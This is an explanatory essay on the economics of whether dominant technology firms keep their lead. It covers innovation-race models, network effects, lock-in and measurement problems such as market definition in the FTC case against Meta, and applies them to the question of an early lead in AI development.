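# Whether dominant technology firms keep their lead, and what this suggests about an early lead in AI

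## What it means for a firm to keep its lead

Economists use the term "persistence of leadership" for how long a firm stays the largest in its market after becoming the largest. Some technology firms have led their markets for decades, while others have lost the lead within a few years. Economists have argued since at least the 1940s about which outcome to expect. Here, an incumbent is a firm already established in a market, usually its leader, and an entrant is a new firm that competes with incumbents.

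### Schumpeter and Chandler

The classic reason to expect leading firms to fall comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (Schumpeter 1950, first published in 1942) describes capitalism as a process of "creative destruction", in which new goods, production methods and kinds of organisation keep replacing the existing structure of industry. Economists of the time mostly studied price competition between firms selling similar goods. Schumpeter thought this was less important than competition from new goods, methods and kinds of organisation, which threatens existing firms' "foundations and their very lives". A small shop, for example, has less to fear from another small shop than from a department store, mail-order house or supermarket.

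Schumpeter's account of creative destruction is more qualified than the constant turnover at the top that people often take it to mean. In a footnote, he wrote that the upheavals come in "discrete rushes" with quieter spells between them. He credited large firms with much of the rise in living standards. He also accepted that a single seller could hold a market for decades, though "only by alertness and energy". This makes the thesis hard to refute, because anyone can say that a leader that lasted must have been alert. His evidence consists of technologies and trades that gave way to others, such as the mail coach to the airplane, and he did not count how many leading firms fell.

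The business historian Alfred Chandler made the best-known case for expecting leaders to last in *Scale and Scope* (1990), which compared the 200 largest industrial companies in each of the United States, Britain and Germany at three dates, given by The New York Review of Books as 1917, 1930 and 1948. *The Capabilities of Industrial Capitalism*, a review by Langlois (1992), summarises the argument. Railways and the telegraph cut the cost of moving goods and information, which made it worth producing in very large volumes. To benefit, a firm had to invest in plants big enough for that volume, a distribution network to sell the output, and salaried managers to run it all. The first firms to do so gained large advantages, and a handful of them soon dominated each industry. From then on they competed less on price than on products, processes, marketing and speed in moving into growing markets.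 Chandler's "first mover" is the first firm to build this organisation, which need not be the firm that invented the product.

Chandler did not think such leads were automatic. Henry Ford let rivals catch up, and so did U.S. Steel, which held back partly because it feared the government would break it up. British manufacturers had a head start from the first Industrial Revolution, but many kept to family management and fell behind American and German firms in chemicals and electrical equipment. Langlois thought that Chandler focused too narrowly on the large corporation and understated the role of markets in economic growth. He also had reservations about the period, because Chandler's histories end with the Second World War and Langlois saw signs that industry had more recently begun to change in a rather different way. Sampling is also a problem, because a study of the largest firms will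 mostly miss firms that made the same investments and failed.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a long time to lead. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, observed that a leader who stays in place for 20 years looks durable to Chandler's followers and transient to Schumpeter's, because neither camp had proposed a benchmark. Sutton's benchmark was how long leads would last by chance if the gap between the leader and its nearest rival followed a random walk, in which past changes in the gap don't help predict the next one. If the leader tends to pull away again after the gap narrows, because it is the more capable firm and capability changes slowly, leads will last longer than this benchmark. If a narrowing gap tends to keep narrowing, they will be shorter.

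Leads in a random walk last surprisingly long. When two people bet on coin tosses all evening, one of them is usually ahead for most of it, though neither has any skill. A 20-year lead alone is therefore not evidence that the leader had an advantage. But *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007), which used 23 years of data on 45 Japanese industries, found at least some industries where leaders lasted longer than the random-walk benchmark.

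### Survival, first place, share and profit

"Staying on top" can mean that a firm survives, that it remains the largest, that it keeps a high share of sales, or that it keeps earning high profits. Firms often meet one of these definitions but not another. Ford lost first place in the American car market to General Motors by the early 1930s but is still in business, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether we measure survival or market rank.

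A firm's share is also partly its own choice. In a letter that Chandler found and Langlois cites, Albert Moxham, an executive at the explosives maker Du Pont, argued for aiming at 60% of the market rather than buying out every competitor. Because demand for powder rose and fell, he reasoned, a firm that owned the whole market would have to idle its plants in slack times. A firm with 60% and the lowest costs could keep its plants full by taking sales from the other 40%. Schumpeter similarly held that a monopoly lasts only if the seller does not behave like a monopolist. A firm may therefore hold its share for decades by giving up some of the profit it could have made in any one year.

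Profit is hard to measure, so researchers often use the markup, the difference between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit. But a high markup does not necessarily mean a high profit. Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so even a software firm that barely breaks even will have a large markup. A high markup is also not a reliable sign that a leading firm's position is secure. In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues found that higher markups were associated with more displacement of leading firms.

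### Concentration and turnover

The most common statistic in this field is concentration, the share of sales or assets held by the largest firms at one moment. It is easy to misread as a measure of persistence. The following example shows an invented market with five firms, A to E, and three ways it might look ten years later.

| | Start | Upset | Standstill | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 30% | 25% | 30% | 10% |
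| Firm B | 25% | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Firm C | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Firm D | 15% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Firm E | 10% | 45% | 10% | 30% |
| Leader | A | E | A | E |
| Share of the two largest | 55% | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| Sum of squared shares | 2,250 | 3,000 | 2,250 | 2,250 |

The last row is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that gives extra weight to big firms. It rises sharply in Upset because the smallest firm overtook the leader. It is flat both in Standstill, where nothing changed, and in Reversal, where the whole ranking reversed. Someone who saw only the bottom two rows could not tell Standstill from Reversal, and might well mistake Upset for a case of an entrenched incumbent.

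To measure turnover, a researcher has to follow the firms by name. Researchers usually report a displacement rate, which is the share of leading firms that fall out of a stated top group within a stated period. The choice of group matters. Bessen and colleagues count a firm as displaced if it is among the four largest in its industry and no longer among them four years later. Under a top-four rule applied to Upset over the ten years, firm A still counts as a leader despite losing first place, and the displaced firm is D. The choice of dates also matters, because A could have lost the lead in year three of Standstill and regained it by year eight without the change appearing in the table. If the market tripled in size during Upset, A's sales grew two and a half times while it was losing the lead.

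The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also warns in *State of Competition Appendices* (2022) that concentration measures do not show whether the same firms hold the same shares year after year. The UK itself is an example. According to the CMA's *The State of UK Competition Report 2024* (2024), average concentration in 2022 was close to its 1997 level, but over roughly the same period markups rose by about 10% and the largest firms in most industries became more likely to keep their places.

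### Where a market begins and ends

Every share, rank and displacement rate also depends on which products and places the researcher counts as one market. In their standard test, competition authorities look for the narrowest group of products whose prices a single seller could profitably keep above the competitive level if it controlled them all. If too many buyers would switch to something outside the group, the group is too small.

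Researchers studying a whole economy cannot run this test thousands of times, so they use official industry codes, which are much broader. *State of Competition Appendices* notes that the British code for making pharmaceutical preparations covers a vast number of drugs that cannot substitute for one another, so a company could sell every dose of one medicine and still appear to have a small market share. The codes are also national, although shops may compete within one town and manufacturers across the world. The main British dataset assigns all of a firm's revenue to its primary industry, so a company that operates in two industries looks too large in one and is missing from the other.

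Defining a market broadly tends to make leads look smaller and steadier than they are in the markets where firms compete. *Concentration and business dynamics in product markets*, an OECD study by Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues (2025), found that product markets in Europe are more concentrated than whole industries, and that there is more movement among their leaders.

A technology firm's market share can depend on which competitors are counted, as it did in the US government's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that the two apps competed only with Snapchat and a minor app called MeWe, in a market for "personal social networking". The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) added TikTok and YouTube to the market, which reduced Meta's share of the time people spent to around 30%. Without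 YouTube, the share was 54% by the FTC's expert's estimate, or 42% using data from an outside firm. The same expert got 62% by counting daily users instead of time. The court preferred time because most people use several of these apps and would be counted more than once, but it conceded that time overstates the importance of video.

The court ruled that Meta held no monopoly. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that, as of October 2026, the FTC was asking an appeals court to revive the case. Whatever the outcome of the appeal, the evidence at trial shows why it is hard to judge whether a firm has kept its lead. Facebook and Instagram grew by showing people their friends' posts, but Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. Most of the rest goes to short videos from strangers. Meta may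 have kept its lead in one market for 15 years, or that market may have shrunk while Meta moved into another, where TikTok was already strong. Whether a dataset records this as persistence or displacement depends on how its compilers defined the market.

### What protects a lead and what ends it

Several mechanisms can keep an incumbent in place. With economies of scale, cost per unit falls as output grows, so the biggest producer can undercut smaller ones. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. A messaging app, for example, is more useful when more of a user's contacts have it. Markets with strong network effects can tip, meaning that they move towards a single winner. Switching costs are the money, time and relearning that a customer faces in changing supplier. Lock-in occurs when users stay with a technology,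 even if a better one exists, because switching alone would leave them worse off. An incumbent can also make a killer acquisition, which means buying a young rival to stop its competing product.

Other forces work against the incumbent. One is the replacement effect, in which an incumbent has less reason than an entrant to develop a new product that would displace profits the incumbent already earns. Another is a platform shift, a change in the technology on which products are built, such as the move from mainframes to personal computers. A platform shift can make an incumbent's scale or its stock of compatible products worth much less.

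### The question about AI and the evidence on firms

Some writers expect an early leader in AI to become impossible to overtake, and people cite the history of firms both for and against this. In the strongest version of the worry, the leader gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough of an advantage to achieve complete world domination. A more modest measure is the capability lead, which is how far one developer's best system is ahead of the next developer's. The same lead can be expressed as a clock-time lead, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position.

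The evidence on firms is of four kinds, each with limits. Formal models show when, under certain assumptions, an incumbent will out-invest its challengers or users will be locked in, but not how often those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments can change one condition at a time, but the stakes are small and they last hours instead of decades. Counts of displaced leaders come closest to answering the question, but most of them average over many ordinary industries, and they do not explain why any leader fell. Concentration statistics cover whole economies and have the limitation already described.

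Researchers have also tested the theory of disruptive innovation, which offers a specific reason why well-run incumbents fail. These tests can find cases that do not fit the theory, but the results depend heavily on who classifies the cases. Company histories give the most detail about how firms lost or kept a lead, though they focus heavily on famous firms. Acquisition data can reveal which young rivals incumbents bought and which projects they then dropped, but researchers can only guess what those rivals would have become on their own. Antitrust interventions are the closest thing to an experiment on a real monopolist, except that governments choose the targets and the technology keeps changing during the litigation. The AI industry's own record bears most directly on the question, but it covers only a few years.

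## Models of when a leader out-invests its challengers

The leading firm in a market can usually afford more research than a new challenger. Since the 1960s, economists have built formal models of whether it also has more to gain from that research. The results depend heavily on a few assumptions, which an invented example can illustrate. An incumbent is the only seller of a product and earns a profit of 100 when a moderately better version becomes possible. If the incumbent develops the better version, its profit rises to 120. If an entrant develops it instead, the two firms compete, and the entrant earns 50 and the incumbent 30.

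### The replacement effect

Suppose no other firm can develop the new version. If the incumbent develops it, the new profit of 120 replaces the 100 it already earns, so it will spend at most 20 on the research. A firm with no existing profit would spend up to the 50 it would earn. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) made this argument, and Jean Tirole later named it the replacement effect.

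Arrow compared the gain from inventing a process that cuts the cost of making one unit from c to c′ in two industries. In one, a monopolist is the only producer and the only possible inventor. In the other, many firms compete at a price equal to c, and an outside inventor charges them a royalty on each unit. Economists call the invention "drastic" if it cuts costs so much that even a monopolist using it would charge less than c. In that case, the old process doesn't limit the outside inventor's royalty, and the inventor collects a full monopoly profit, P′. The monopolist could also earn P′ but would lose its old profit P, so it gains only P′ − P.

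If the saving is smaller, the royalty cannot exceed c − c′, because firms would go back to the old process if it did. The outside inventor still gains more than the monopolist would, because a competitive industry makes more units than a monopolist and the inventor collects the saving on each one.

Arrow's monopolist faces no challengers, so this does not show that leading firms will fall. Arrow wrote that a temporary monopoly, which leaves room for new firms with their own innovations, is closer to competition for his purposes. His result also concerns cheaper ways of making the same product. A monopolist with a new product can sell it alongside the old one, at different prices to different customers. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that this can reverse Arrow's ranking and give the monopolist more to gain from innovating than a competitive firm.

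### Outbidding the entrant

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modelled a contest in which the entrant can also try to develop the new version. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) describes their model alongside competing models. The contest works like an auction. The firm that spends the most on research is certain to win a patent, which keeps everyone else from using the new technology.

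The entrant will spend up to 50 to win the patent. The incumbent will earn 120 if it wins and 30 if it loses, so it will spend up to 90. By spending just over 50, the incumbent wins the patent and remains a monopolist. It ends up with almost 70, which is less than the 100 it earned before the threat appeared but much more than the 30 it would earn if it lost. Economists call this pre-emption, because the incumbent invests to get the technology before the entrant can.

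The incumbent can outbid the entrant because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms combined, in this case 120 compared with 80. A monopolist selling both versions could copy the prices that two rivals would set, so it should never earn less than their combined profit. Tirole called this the efficiency effect. The threat of entry raises the incumbent's gain from 20 to 90, even though the technology is the same.

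Gilbert lists several conditions for pre-emption. The entrant must have no other way into the market, because the incumbent would have to win another patent for each extra route while still protecting the same 90. The incumbent must also be a monopolist. If there are many identical incumbents and the invention cuts costs only slightly, a new firm will outbid all of them, because an existing firm that wins adds only a little to the profit it already has.

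Pre-emption also requires that the winner can't sell the patent, as Salant (1982) showed in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. In the example, an entrant that won the patent could sell it to the incumbent at any price between 50 and 90, and both would be better off. Suppose the price is 70. Winning is then worth 70 to the entrant. It is also worth 70 to the incumbent, which would otherwise have to pay 70 of its 120 for the patent. The two values are equal at any other price as well, so the firm with lower research costs wins. The incumbent stays a monopolist either way, but if the entrant has lower research costs, the incumbent has to buy the patent from it.

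### Uncertain discovery

In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model, which Gilbert also describes, spending more on research raises a firm's chance of making a discovery at each moment, but either the incumbent or the entrant may succeed first. Reinganum found that the incumbent invests less than the entrant when the innovation is drastic.

The reason is easier to see if the example changes so that the new version makes the old product worthless. Whichever firm develops it earns 150, and the other earns nothing. In an auction, both firms would bid up to 150. But when discovery is uncertain, the entrant might fail, and the incumbent would then keep its 100 without doing any research, so its own success would add only 50. Success is worth 150 to the incumbent only if the entrant would otherwise have made the discovery. The entrant has no existing profit, so success is worth 150 to it whether or not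 the incumbent would otherwise have made the discovery.

The following table applies this reasoning to both innovations, simplified to a single chance at discovery.

| Chance that the entrant would otherwise succeed | Incumbent's expected gain, moderate innovation | Incumbent's expected gain, drastic innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 50 |
| 50% | 55 | 100 |
| 100% | 90 | 150 |
| *Entrant's gain, for comparison* | *50* | *150* |

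With the drastic innovation, the incumbent has less to gain than the entrant, unless the entrant is certain to succeed, in which case they have the same to gain. With the moderate innovation, the incumbent has more to gain if the entrant's chance of success is above about 43%. A leader can therefore keep its lead even when success is uncertain. Gilbert notes that when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, one can easily construct plausible cases in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate.

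In 1985 Reinganum extended the model to many challengers and a series of drastic innovations. Each winner becomes the next incumbent, and every challenger then invests more than the incumbent does. This model is the closest in this section to Schumpeter's creative destruction.

### Races in which past research counts

In Reinganum's 1983 model, a firm's chance of discovery depends only on its current spending. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can pull ahead.

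In models at the other extreme, a firm makes the discovery as soon as its total research passes a known threshold. Even a tiny lead can then be decisive, because the follower knows that the leader can answer any challenge and still finish first. The follower gives up, and the leader can continue its research as if it had no rivals. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that stays in front by blocking the wind of the boats behind, without putting up more sail.

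Luck makes a lead less secure. If firms must complete several stages of research and cannot predict how long each will take, a follower can catch up or overtake the leader, although the leader is still more likely to win. In Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations, published in 2003, a firm's chance of discovery depends on both its current spending and its accumulated knowledge, and a leader may cut its spending and rely on what it already knows. If each addition to knowledge helps less than the one before, the follower always invests more than the leader. Even if each addition helps more, a follower with enough knowledge will try to close the gap.

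The leader in these races is the firm ahead in research, which may not be the firm with the most customers. An incumbent could be far behind in the race to replace its own product.

### Learning by doing

Firms also learn by producing. If each unit a firm makes lowers the cost of later units, an early sale brings in revenue and also makes the firm a stronger competitor for the next sale. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, modelled two firms with somewhat different products that compete on price for one buyer after another. They asked whether the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and whether that chance grows with its lead.

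Both are true if the firms care very little about future profits or care about them a great deal. When they care very little, the firm with lower costs charges less and usually wins, so a small lead that began with one buyer's taste can grow.

But Cabral and Riordan constructed cases in which neither is true, even when a firm reaches its lowest cost after only two sales. A follower can have a strong reason to cut its price because its costs can still fall, while a leader at the bottom of its learning curve has nothing more to learn. They also found that when the leader's advantage grows with its lead, learning makes the firms worse off but benefits society, probably because the firms give away the savings in low prices as they compete for early sales. If a firm can avoid its fixed costs by leaving the market, the leader may also have a reason to price low enough to drive its rival out.

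*Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) analyses a model in which a firm's experience grows with production and otherwise fades. If the gains from experience shrink fast enough as a firm accumulates more of it, a large market stays divided among many firms. If they don't shrink, one firm's experience can keep growing, and the market may become concentrated.

### Step-by-step competition and the inverted U

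In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied how the intensity of competition affects innovation by firms already in the market. Each industry in their model has two firms, which are either level or one technological step apart. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 100 and the firm behind it earns nothing. When the firms are level, each earns between 0 and 50, depending on how well they can avoid undercutting each other's prices.

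Suppose a leader earns 100 and a follower earns nothing. If competition is weak and level firms earn 40 each, taking the lead adds 60 to a level firm's profit, and catching up adds 40 to a follower's. If competition is intense and level firms earn 10 each, those gains become 90 and 10. More intense competition therefore encourages level firms to innovate, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect, and discourages followers, which they call the Schumpeterian effect.

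The overall effect depends on how much time industries spend in each state. Where competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so industries stay level for long periods and more competition speeds up innovation. Where competition is intense, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so industries spend most of their time with a leader and a follower, and more competition slows innovation. For some values of the model's parameters, a graph of innovation against competition is therefore an inverted U.

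The model also implies that leads last longer where competition is more intense. Gilbert describes a bidding model by Jan Boone with a similar result. The most efficient firm will pay the most for a better process when competition is aggressive, and the least efficient firm will when competition is weak. But Aghion and colleagues assume that whenever a leader innovates, the follower automatically learns to copy the leader's previous technology, so no firm can ever get more than one step ahead.

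"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" tests its model on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. It measures innovation by patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, and competition by how low profits were as a share of sales. Innovation followed an inverted U as competition increased, peaking near the median industry, where profits were about 5% of sales. The curve held up when the paper used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. More competitive industries also had wider productivity gaps between firms, as the model predicts. When innovation was measured by research spending, with far fewer observations, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

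Later reviews only partly support the curve. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, concluded that the evidence strongly supports the view that competition spurs innovation, which matches only the rising half of the curve. He also objected that models in this tradition often equate more competition with more imitation, so it is unsurprising that competition discourages innovation in them. This objection applies better to some related models than to the 2005 one, in which the ease of copying is fixed and more competition means less collusion.

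ITIF's *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), a think-tank article arguing against the view that big firms are bad for markets, reports that an analysis of 95 studies found a positive average effect of firm size on innovation. This does not test the falling half of the inverted U, because a large firm can face intense competition. It is safer to read the inverted U as a finding about British industries in those years than as a general law. The patent data also do not show whether the same firms kept their lead.

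### Conditions for persistence and displacement

In these models, a leader tends to keep its position when:

- the old product still sells after the new one appears, and the threat of entry is serious enough to make the leader invest;
- the biggest spender reliably gets the new technology, and there is no other way into the market;
- research accumulates towards a predictable goal, so that followers give up;
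- costs keep falling with experience, and the leader's lower costs win it the next sale;
- followers would earn little by catching up, because competition between level firms is intense.

A leader tends to lose its position when:

- the new product makes the old one worthless, and nobody can predict who will develop it;
- the leader thinks entry is unlikely and protects its existing profit, but an entrant succeeds anyway;
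- past research gives no advantage, or the leader relies on it and cuts its spending;
- the benefits of experience run out, so followers can reach the same costs.

We can't tell from a model alone which of these conditions hold in a real industry. In the moderate innovation example, an incumbent has less to gain than the entrant if it estimates the entrant's chance at 20%, but more if it estimates 60%. The model doesn't show which estimate a real firm's managers would make, or whether they would notice the entrant at all. Measuring these incentives takes data on particular firms, such as the hard-drive makers in Igami's 2017 study, which *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes.

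## Models of network effects and lock-in

Customers can also keep a leading firm in place, even if it does no more research than its rivals and its costs are no lower. If its product has a network effect, each buyer has a reason to choose what other buyers choose. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several ways a network effect can arise. Telephones have a direct network effect, because a telephone is more useful when there are more people to call. Personal computers have an indirect one, because programmers write more software for a kind of computer that many people own. Cars have a weaker network effect, but foreign carmakers' early sales still suffered because buyers knew that fewer garages could service their cars.

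### Critical mass

In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, asked how a new communications service could get started if it was worthless to its first subscriber. His main example was video calling. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) explains his model.

In a simple model of network effects, the amount a person will pay for a service is proportional to the share of the population that already subscribes. Suppose the price is 0.16, and the amounts people would pay if everyone subscribed are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If half the population subscribes, each person will pay half their full amount. The service is then worth the price to anyone whose full amount is at least 0.32, which is 68% of the population, so it grows. It stops growing at 80%, when the only people who find it worth the price are those who already subscribe.

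The numbers also balance at 20%, but this balance is unstable. If only 19% subscribe, just 16% find the service worth the price, and subscribers leave until none remain. If 21% subscribe, 24% find it worth the price, and subscriptions grow to 80%, so 20% is the service's critical mass. A higher price raises the critical mass, and at any price above 0.25 the service loses all its subscribers even if everyone subscribes at first.

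Rohlfs suggested giving the service free to a carefully chosen group for a limited time, or starting with a low price and raising it gradually. He warned that the promotion could be ruinously expensive. But most people care about reaching only a few contacts, so a small group can sustain a service. Schmalensee notes that Facebook's strategy of launching at universities could have come from Rohlfs's paper. An entrant may therefore need to win over only one close-knit group at a time.

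### Expectations and compatibility

Rohlfs's subscribers can leave at any time, so they only need to know who subscribes now. Someone who buys a durable machine also has to guess who else will buy one later. In Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model, buyers guess how large each firm's network will be, firms decide how much to sell, and the guesses have to turn out right. More than one set of guesses can turn out right. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. If they expect several firms to share the market, that can also come true. An expected lead in users has the same effect on competition as lower production costs. *Compatibility and Market Structure for Network Goods* also shows that firms with identical technology can end up with extremely unequal sales.

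If all the products are compatible, their users form a single network. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the only possible outcome is then that the firms share the market equally. This gives a large firm a reason to resist compatibility. If a leader has 80 million users and its rival has 20 million, connecting the two networks gives the leader's customers 20 million more contacts and the rival's customers 80 million more.

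*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of this research, gives examples of dominant firms resisting compatibility with rivals. The dominant Bell telephone system declined to connect with new independent companies. The maker of the word processor WordPerfect sought compatibility with WordStar when WordStar was dominant, and later fought compatibility with WordPerfect's own challengers.

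In 1986 Katz and Shapiro considered firms that sell below cost to build an early lead. Suppose buyers arrive in two waves, and network effects are strong enough that the second wave would follow the first if prices equalled costs. Technology A costs 10 per unit to produce for both waves, while B costs 13 for the first and 8 for the second. A is cheaper overall, since producing one unit for each wave costs 20 with A and 21 with B. If nobody owns either technology and both sell at cost, the first wave chooses A and the second follows.

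If a different firm owns each technology, B wins. Whichever firm wins the first wave can charge the second wave extra for its larger network. In the second period, B's owner also has a cost advantage of 2, while A's owner has a disadvantage of 2. Winning the first wave is worth 4 more per unit to B's owner, so it will cut its first price by 4 more than A's owner will, which outweighs A's initial cost advantage of 3. When only one technology has an owner, that technology has the advantage, because nobody will take early losses to promote the other.

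Price cuts can therefore overcome an early lead, and can even give the later technology too much of an advantage. Farrell and Klemperer think price cuts are more often too weak, because firms would have to predict profits far ahead and fund the losses in the meantime. They expect the resulting bias to favour established firms.

### Waiting for others to switch

Users may all stay with an old technology even if every one of them would be better off with a new one. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1985 model shows how users who choose in turn could avoid this. If two groups would both gain from switching together, the group that chooses first can switch and rely on the other to follow. In theory, the same logic applies to any number of users. But Farrell and Klemperer find it much less convincing with many users, because the first has to trust everyone after it to reason the same way. If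 they don't, the first user could be left with a technology that hardly anyone else uses.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied gradual transitions from an old technology to a new one. The first users to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so they may not switch even when switching would be better overall. Economists call this excess inertia. Some users need to move together, while others each want someone else to go first. Farrell and Saloner compared the second group to penguins at the edge of the water, where the first one in is most exposed to predators. The opposite problem, excess momentum, can arise because people who switch may ignore the harm to those left behind on the old technology. A temporary price cut by the incumbent can also keep an entrant out permanently.

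Small uncertainties about timing can stop companies from switching to a better technology, even when all of them would gain. Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz showed this in a 2005 model that Farrell and Klemperer describe. Suppose that two companies each earn 5 a day while both use the old software and would each earn 6 if both used the new one. If only one switches, it earns nothing and the other earns 3 a day until the other switches too. They agree on a date, but neither can control exactly when it will be ready, and each is equally likely to be first. Delaying by a day gains a company 5 if it would have been first and costs it 3 if it would have been second. Both therefore want to switch slightly later than planned, whatever date they choose, so they never switch.

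### Arthur's model of lock-in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known model of how chance can determine which technology wins. It considers two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be type R or type S. The numbers below illustrate what each technology is worth to each type.

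| | Value of technology A | Value of technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 7 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S adopter | 7 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first, every R chooses A and every S chooses B. If the first five arrivals are R, R, S, R and R, A has four adopters and B has one. The next S still chooses B, because A's lead of three adds only 0.3 to A's relative value, and an S values B by 3 more than A before counting adopters. A's lead therefore goes up by one when an R arrives and down by one when an S arrives, like a running count of heads minus tails.

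When A is 30 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 3 and an S is indifferent between the two technologies. Once A is 31 ahead, an S prefers it by 0.1. An R already preferred A, so everyone then chooses A, and each new adopter increases its advantage. The same happens for B if it gets 31 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out the mathematics of this random walk, which is certain to reach one of the two limits eventually. Each technology has a 50% chance of winning from an even start. If A is 15 ahead, its chance is about 75%.

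Lock-in can happen while market shares are still almost even, so it would not be visible in a concentration statistic from that day. With these numbers, lock-in takes a little over 900 adopters on average. If it happened after the 921st, the winner would have 476 adopters and the loser 445, which puts the winner's share under 52%. That share would then rise towards 100%.

The result depends on each adopter making a technology more attractive to the next. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, compares this with two alternatives. Earlier adopters don't change a technology's attractiveness under constant returns, but they reduce it under diminishing returns, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive after the best dam sites have been used.

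| Effect of each earlier adopter | Choice of the next adopter if A is 31 ahead | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.1 (increasing returns) | R and S both choose A | One technology's share approaches 100% |
| None (constant returns) | R chooses A, S chooses B | Shares approach 50% each |
| Subtracts 0.1 (diminishing returns) | R and S both choose B | Shares approach 50% each |

Chance still affects adoption under constant returns, but it matters less as the market grows. After 10,000 adopters, the gap between the technologies is typically around 100, or 1% of the total. Under diminishing returns, the gap can't grow much beyond 30, because any technology that gets further ahead loses the next adopter.

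Lock-in also makes it difficult for a government to change the outcome. When A is 31 adopters ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would make an S choose B again. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 7 for an S and 13 for an R, and these amounts rise with every further adopter of A.

In Arthur's model, adopters can't wait, can't use both technologies, and keep what they choose. No firm owns either technology or sets its price. Adopters also ignore what later adopters will do, an assumption that Farrell and Klemperer think fits technologies that improve through experience better than it fits most network products. Lock-in isn't necessarily weaker when adopters look ahead. If they take an early lead as a sign of which technology will win, a much smaller lead could be decisive.

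### What weakens tipping

A market is less likely to tip when people can use several services at once, which economists call multi-homing. In 2011 Schmalensee had two video-calling services on one computer, so had no reason to care which would become more popular. MySpace's early lead in social networking didn't protect it from Facebook, because people could join both or switch easily. An incumbent can prevent multi-homing with contracts that require customers or software makers to deal only with it.

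Converters and other forms of interoperability make the size of each network less important. If a converter gave each adopter in the worked example 80% of the benefit of the other technology's users, a lead of one adopter would be worth 0.02 instead of 0.1. A technology would then have to get more than 150 adopters ahead to lock in the market, instead of 30. Each firm would prefer a one-way converter that lets its own customers reach the rival's network but doesn't let the rival's customers reach its own.

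Stronger differences in taste also help several products survive. If each type preferred its own technology by 6 units instead of 3, lock-in would require a lead of more than 60 adopters and would take about four times as many adopters on average. Farrell and Klemperer give Apple as an example of a minority product that survived in a niche. Such niches can disappear if network effects get stronger or the dominant network grows, as is already happening with small languages.

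Local networks can split a market in a similar way, because people who mostly deal with one another lose little by choosing a different product from everyone else. Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of adoption level off. In the worked example, a technology that stopped improving after 20 adopters could gain at most 2 units, less than the 3 needed to change anyone's choice.

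Rapid market growth helps entrants because new users soon outnumber existing ones, so an early user of the new product doesn't stay in a small network for long. A large customer can also help, since its choice changes which product everyone else will want.

An entrant's product can also be good enough to overcome the incumbent's network. Andy Grove, when he ran Intel, had a rule of thumb that an incompatible product must be "ten times better". A smaller improvement may succeed if the entrant pays people to switch, and each user it wins makes the next one cheaper to win. The entrant could also promise a very low price if few others join, so that nobody risks much by joining first. Farrell and Klemperer note that such contracts are uncommon. A young firm might not have the money to keep the promise, and buyers might not trust it to.

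Whether an incumbent keeps its lead also depends on its pricing. In some models that Farrell and Klemperer review, a leader that cares mostly about immediate profit charges high prices and tends to lose share, while a more patient leader keeps prices low to protect its position.

### Two-sided platforms and user data

A two-sided platform connects two groups that need each other. Shoppers want a credit card that many shops accept, and shops want to accept a card that many shoppers carry. The platform needs a critical mass of both, but its owner can attract one group by charging the other very little.

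These platforms don't always tip, because members of the same group may compete with one another. A buyer at an online auction benefits from more sellers but not from more rival bidders. Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg, cited by Farrell and Klemperer, show that two marketplaces can coexist if the drawback to buyers of slightly more rivals per seller outweighs the benefit of a bigger market. A market can also be highly concentrated without having tipped, because one platform may simply be better. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* therefore measures tipping as the difference between a market's expected concentration and the concentration a model predicts without indirect network effects.

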